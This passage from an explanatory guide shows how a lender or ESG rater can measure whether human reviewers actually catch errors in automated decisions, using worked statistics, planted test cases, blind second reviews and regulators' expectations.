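The lender's team does much better than chance, since random reversals would correct only about 12 of the 160. But it leaves more mistakes than no review would, because it approves 92 people whom the lender's standards would exclude. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish detecting errors from the more demanding goal of intervening when the system is wrong and trusting it when it is right. The team has some success at detecting errors but does not meet the more demanding goal.

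The reviewers' work could still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Correcting a wrong refusal would have to be worth more than about 1.4 times the cost of a wrong approval (92 ÷ 64). The lender would also have to cover the cost of the reviewers' time, which is more than five hours for each wrong refusal corrected.

### Averages that hide unequal review

A lender should break review times down by score, because an average review time of ten minutes may hide two very different kinds of review. For example, the average is ten minutes if underwriters spend 42 minutes on each of the 400 files nearest the cut-off and 2 minutes on each of the other 1,600.

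The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, found a similar pattern in hiring. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report on automated recruitment, describes frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In the chapter's case study, a manager is trained to review everyone but only glances at candidates the software marks red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even if other candidates for the same job received a real review.

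Differences between groups of applicants can be hidden in the same way. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 refused applicants recently moved to the country.

| | Recent arrivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 400 | 1,600 |
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 8 (20%) | 56 (47%) |
| Right refusals reversed | 23 | 69 |
| Override rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Reviewers override the software at the same rate for both groups, but a recent arrival whom the software wrongly refused is less than half as likely to get the loan after review as a wrongly refused applicant from the other group. An equality check that compared only override rates would miss this difference.

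### Inserting applications with known errors

In practice, the lender doesn't know which refusals are the 160 wrong ones. One way to estimate the catch rate is to add test applications with known errors to the reviewers' queue. The lender could take old files, remove the applicants' identities and plant one mistake in each, such as another person's court judgment or an income with a missing zero.

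*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) used this method in an experiment on people checking an AI agent's programming work. Each participant completed six tasks, some with no defect, some with an obvious defect and some with one that was easy to miss. The study distinguishes three things that a lender might otherwise confuse:

- perceived oversight, or how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work;
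- behavioural oversight, or what they visibly did to check it;
- effective oversight, or whether they found the planted defect and dealt with it.

A staff survey measures only what reviewers report, and a log of opened documents measures only which documents they opened. An underwriter can open every document and still miss an incorrect court judgment in the applicant's file.

A lender should also copy the mix of tasks. Obvious errors show whether reviewers are paying attention, and subtle ones show how well they investigate. The lender also needs files with no error to measure false reversals, because without them a reviewer could get a perfect result by approving everybody.

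Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. The usual approximation for the 95% range is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) = 0.40 ± 0.14,

or roughly 26% to 54%. This is precise enough to contradict a manager who says the team catches two-thirds of errors. It is not precise enough to show that a rise to 46% next month is a real improvement. To get within 5 percentage points either way, the lender would need about 370 test cases, which would take some 62 hours to review.

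Results for individuals are even less certain. An underwriter who catches 4 of 10 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so a lender should not rank or discipline staff on one month's tests.

The result also applies only to the kinds of error the lender planted. If all 50 were duplicated bills, the result does not show how often reviewers spot a stranger's court judgment. Mistakes that only a phone call would reveal are especially hard to test, because someone has to play the applicant or the phone company.

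Test cases can also change the behaviour they measure. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, and describes software that projects fictional threats into X-ray security images to keep screeners alert. The screeners learn at once whether they found the threat. A lender that does the same may improve its reviewers' work, but their results would then be better than those of a team that never sees test cases.

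The main ethical limits on testing protect real applicants and staff. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests only where they do not affect individuals or impair the reviewers' performance. A lender has to keep invented applicants out of real credit files and allow extra staff time so that tests do not delay real decisions. It should also tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which files are tests.

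### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another underwriter assesses the same file without knowing the first underwriter's decision. The EDPS contrasts this with sequential review, in which the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. Sequential review can catch mistakes, but it is a poor measure of agreement because the first decision may influence the second.

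Even blind agreement needs careful reading, since two reviewers who uphold nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Suppose they both assess 200 refusals. Each reverses 16, but only 6 of these are the same files. They agree on 180 of the 200 files, or 90%. If each had chosen 16 files at random, they would still have agreed about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, shows how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

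(0.90 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) = 0.32.

A kappa of 1 would mean that the reviewers agreed perfectly, and 0 that they agreed no more than expected by chance. A kappa of 0.32 means that an applicant's chance of a reversal depends heavily on which reviewer handles the file. High agreement would not prove that the reviewers were right, because both could believe the same false entry in the credit file.

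To find out who was right, the lender needs a more thorough second review that checks documents and contacts employers or creditors. Suppose investigators spend an hour on each of 200 randomly chosen refusals and find that 16 were wrong. That suggests an error rate of 8%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 13%, or 100 to 250 wrong refusals a month. Sixteen errors are too few to reliably estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch. The investigations are more useful for estimating how many mistakes there are and identifying what kind, so the lender can plant realistic ones in its test cases.

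The investigation takes 200 hours. It also intrudes on applicants' privacy, because another employee reads their bank statements. If the investigators find that the lender wrongly refused someone, the lender should contact that person and correct the decision, as well as record the error.

### Approving some refused applicants at random

Neither method shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, a lender can approve a small random sample of applicants whose refusals its underwriters upheld. After a year or so, it can compare their default rate with that of applicants who had similar scores but whose refusals the underwriters reversed. If the rates are the same, the underwriters are not identifying the applicants more likely to repay.

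Suppose the lender makes 100 such loans of €2,000 each, and 15 borrowers default. If it loses €1,200 on each default and earns €150 on each loan that is repaid, the experiment costs a net €5,250. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate is wide, roughly 9% to 23%, so the lender would probably need several hundred loans to detect a modest difference between the groups.

The experiment also harms the 15 borrowers, who are left with debt they cannot manage and a damaged credit record. Consumer credit law limits the method too, because a lender may not lend to someone its own assessment shows is unlikely to repay. It can therefore sample only people near the cut-off who pass the affordability check, so the results will reveal little about people with very low scores. A careful lender would keep the loans small and stop if defaults exceeded a limit set in advance. It should never refuse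 good applicants at random to create a comparison group.

Some lenders will reasonably decide against approving a sample of the applicants they would normally refuse. They can instead buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, although those who found credit elsewhere may differ from those who did not.

### What supervisors ask to see

In *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit, the ICO expects firms to log overrides and the reasons for them. It also expects firms to have a test plan that states the sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error, and to report the results to senior managers. Firms should have a way to re-review decisions if a reviewer turns out to be "rogue". The ICO also suggests optional mystery shopping, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

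The EDPS checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but it is also useful to lenders. It lists error detection rate and override frequency as possible performance indicators, and suggests recording how often reviewers disagree. It also recommends periodically testing how well reviewers decide without the system, and auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

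Bank supervisors have stronger powers. Delegated Regulation 2022/439 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) governs how they examine banks that use their own models to calculate capital. They must review the bank's analysis of approvals and its data on rejected applications, including overrides and their justifications, manual decisions and cut-offs. They must also interview staff or obtain written statements, and may run their own tests on samples of files.

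These banks also report an override rate to the ECB. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) define it as the number of customers with overrides divided by all customers in the sample. The ECB uses this rate to judge the model, since frequent overrides may mean that the model misses something important. The rate covers only people who already have credit with the bank, so it excludes refusals that underwriters uphold. An auditor needs a separate figure to assess how the bank treats refused applicants.

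None of these documents sets a minimum catch rate, so a lender has to choose its own target, preferably before it sees the results, and defend it.

### Records and evidence for an auditor

To measure review, the lender needs more than the system's automatic logs. For each case, it should record:

- the reviewer's provisional view, if she gives one before seeing the score;
- which documents she opened, and for how long;
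- what new information she sought and received;
- her decision and her reasons, including when she agreed with the software;
- whether she needed or requested anyone's permission;
- any later complaint, correction or default.

Recording an underwriter's provisional view before she sees the score lets a lender measure automation bias directly. If she first wants to approve a test case, then sees a wrong score and refuses it, the score has made her decision worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording an independent judgement in this way and auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the system, since any rubber-stamping would be among those cases.

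An auditor should ask for the raw log and recalculate the lender's figures from it, then choose some upheld refusals herself and try to reconstruct each review. If every recorded reason is "score below threshold", the reviewers have only repeated the software's decision. She could also ask an underwriter to demonstrate an override, and speak to reviewers without their manager present. She could also ask what the lender changed after its last round of tests, because a lender that measures a 40% catch rate every month and changes nothing is providing little oversight.

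The number of applicants who ask for a review is weak evidence of whether review works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. An auditor can test whether an ordinary applicant can find and use the procedure, and whether the same mistakes recur after successful challenges.

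### Signs that review is a ritual

An override rate near zero is more informative than a high one because it limits how many errors reviewers can have caught. If reviewers reversed only 3 of the 2,000 refusals, they caught at most 3 of the 160 wrong refusals, or about 2%. But if the model made only three mistakes a month, the same override rate could mean reviewers caught all of them, so the lender still needs to estimate how many errors the model makes.

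High agreement with the system also raises the question of whether human review works. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that, in 95% of cases, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The lender's team in the example agreed with the software 92% of the time, as random reviewers would have done. In its 2019 advice, as summarised by Data Protection Report, the ICO also wanted firms to flag suspected rubber-stamping in their regular risk reports.

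Review times of a few seconds are hard to explain. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of someone who must check 100 hundred-page reports a day, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute. An auditor can do the same calculation for a lender using the daily caseload and the length of a typical file.

Another bad sign is that reviewers need permission to disagree with the system or can dispute only a limited number of decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees worked under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy,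 and many processed automated welfare debt notices without properly reviewing them. An auditor could not detect either problem from a lender's override log alone, and should also read the reviewers' targets and bonus rules.

### Measuring checks on ESG data

Most of these measures work at least as well for ESG data, because a company's report usually contains the right answer. A rater can change the unit or year of some extracted figures, put them in the analysts' queue and count how many the analysts correct. It can also measure how often analysts change figures that were already right. For a blind second review, another analyst can extract the same figures separately, and the source page can settle most disagreements.

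The ESG rater should plant errors that raise companies' ratings as well as errors that lower them, because companies seldom report errors in their favour. It can compare results across languages, industries and company sizes instead of groups of applicants. It must remove the planted errors before it publishes a rating.

ESG grades have no real equivalent of sampled approvals. To check the grade itself, the rater can measure whether two analysts who apply the same methodology reach the same result. Close agreement would show that they apply it consistently, but not that the methodology is sound.
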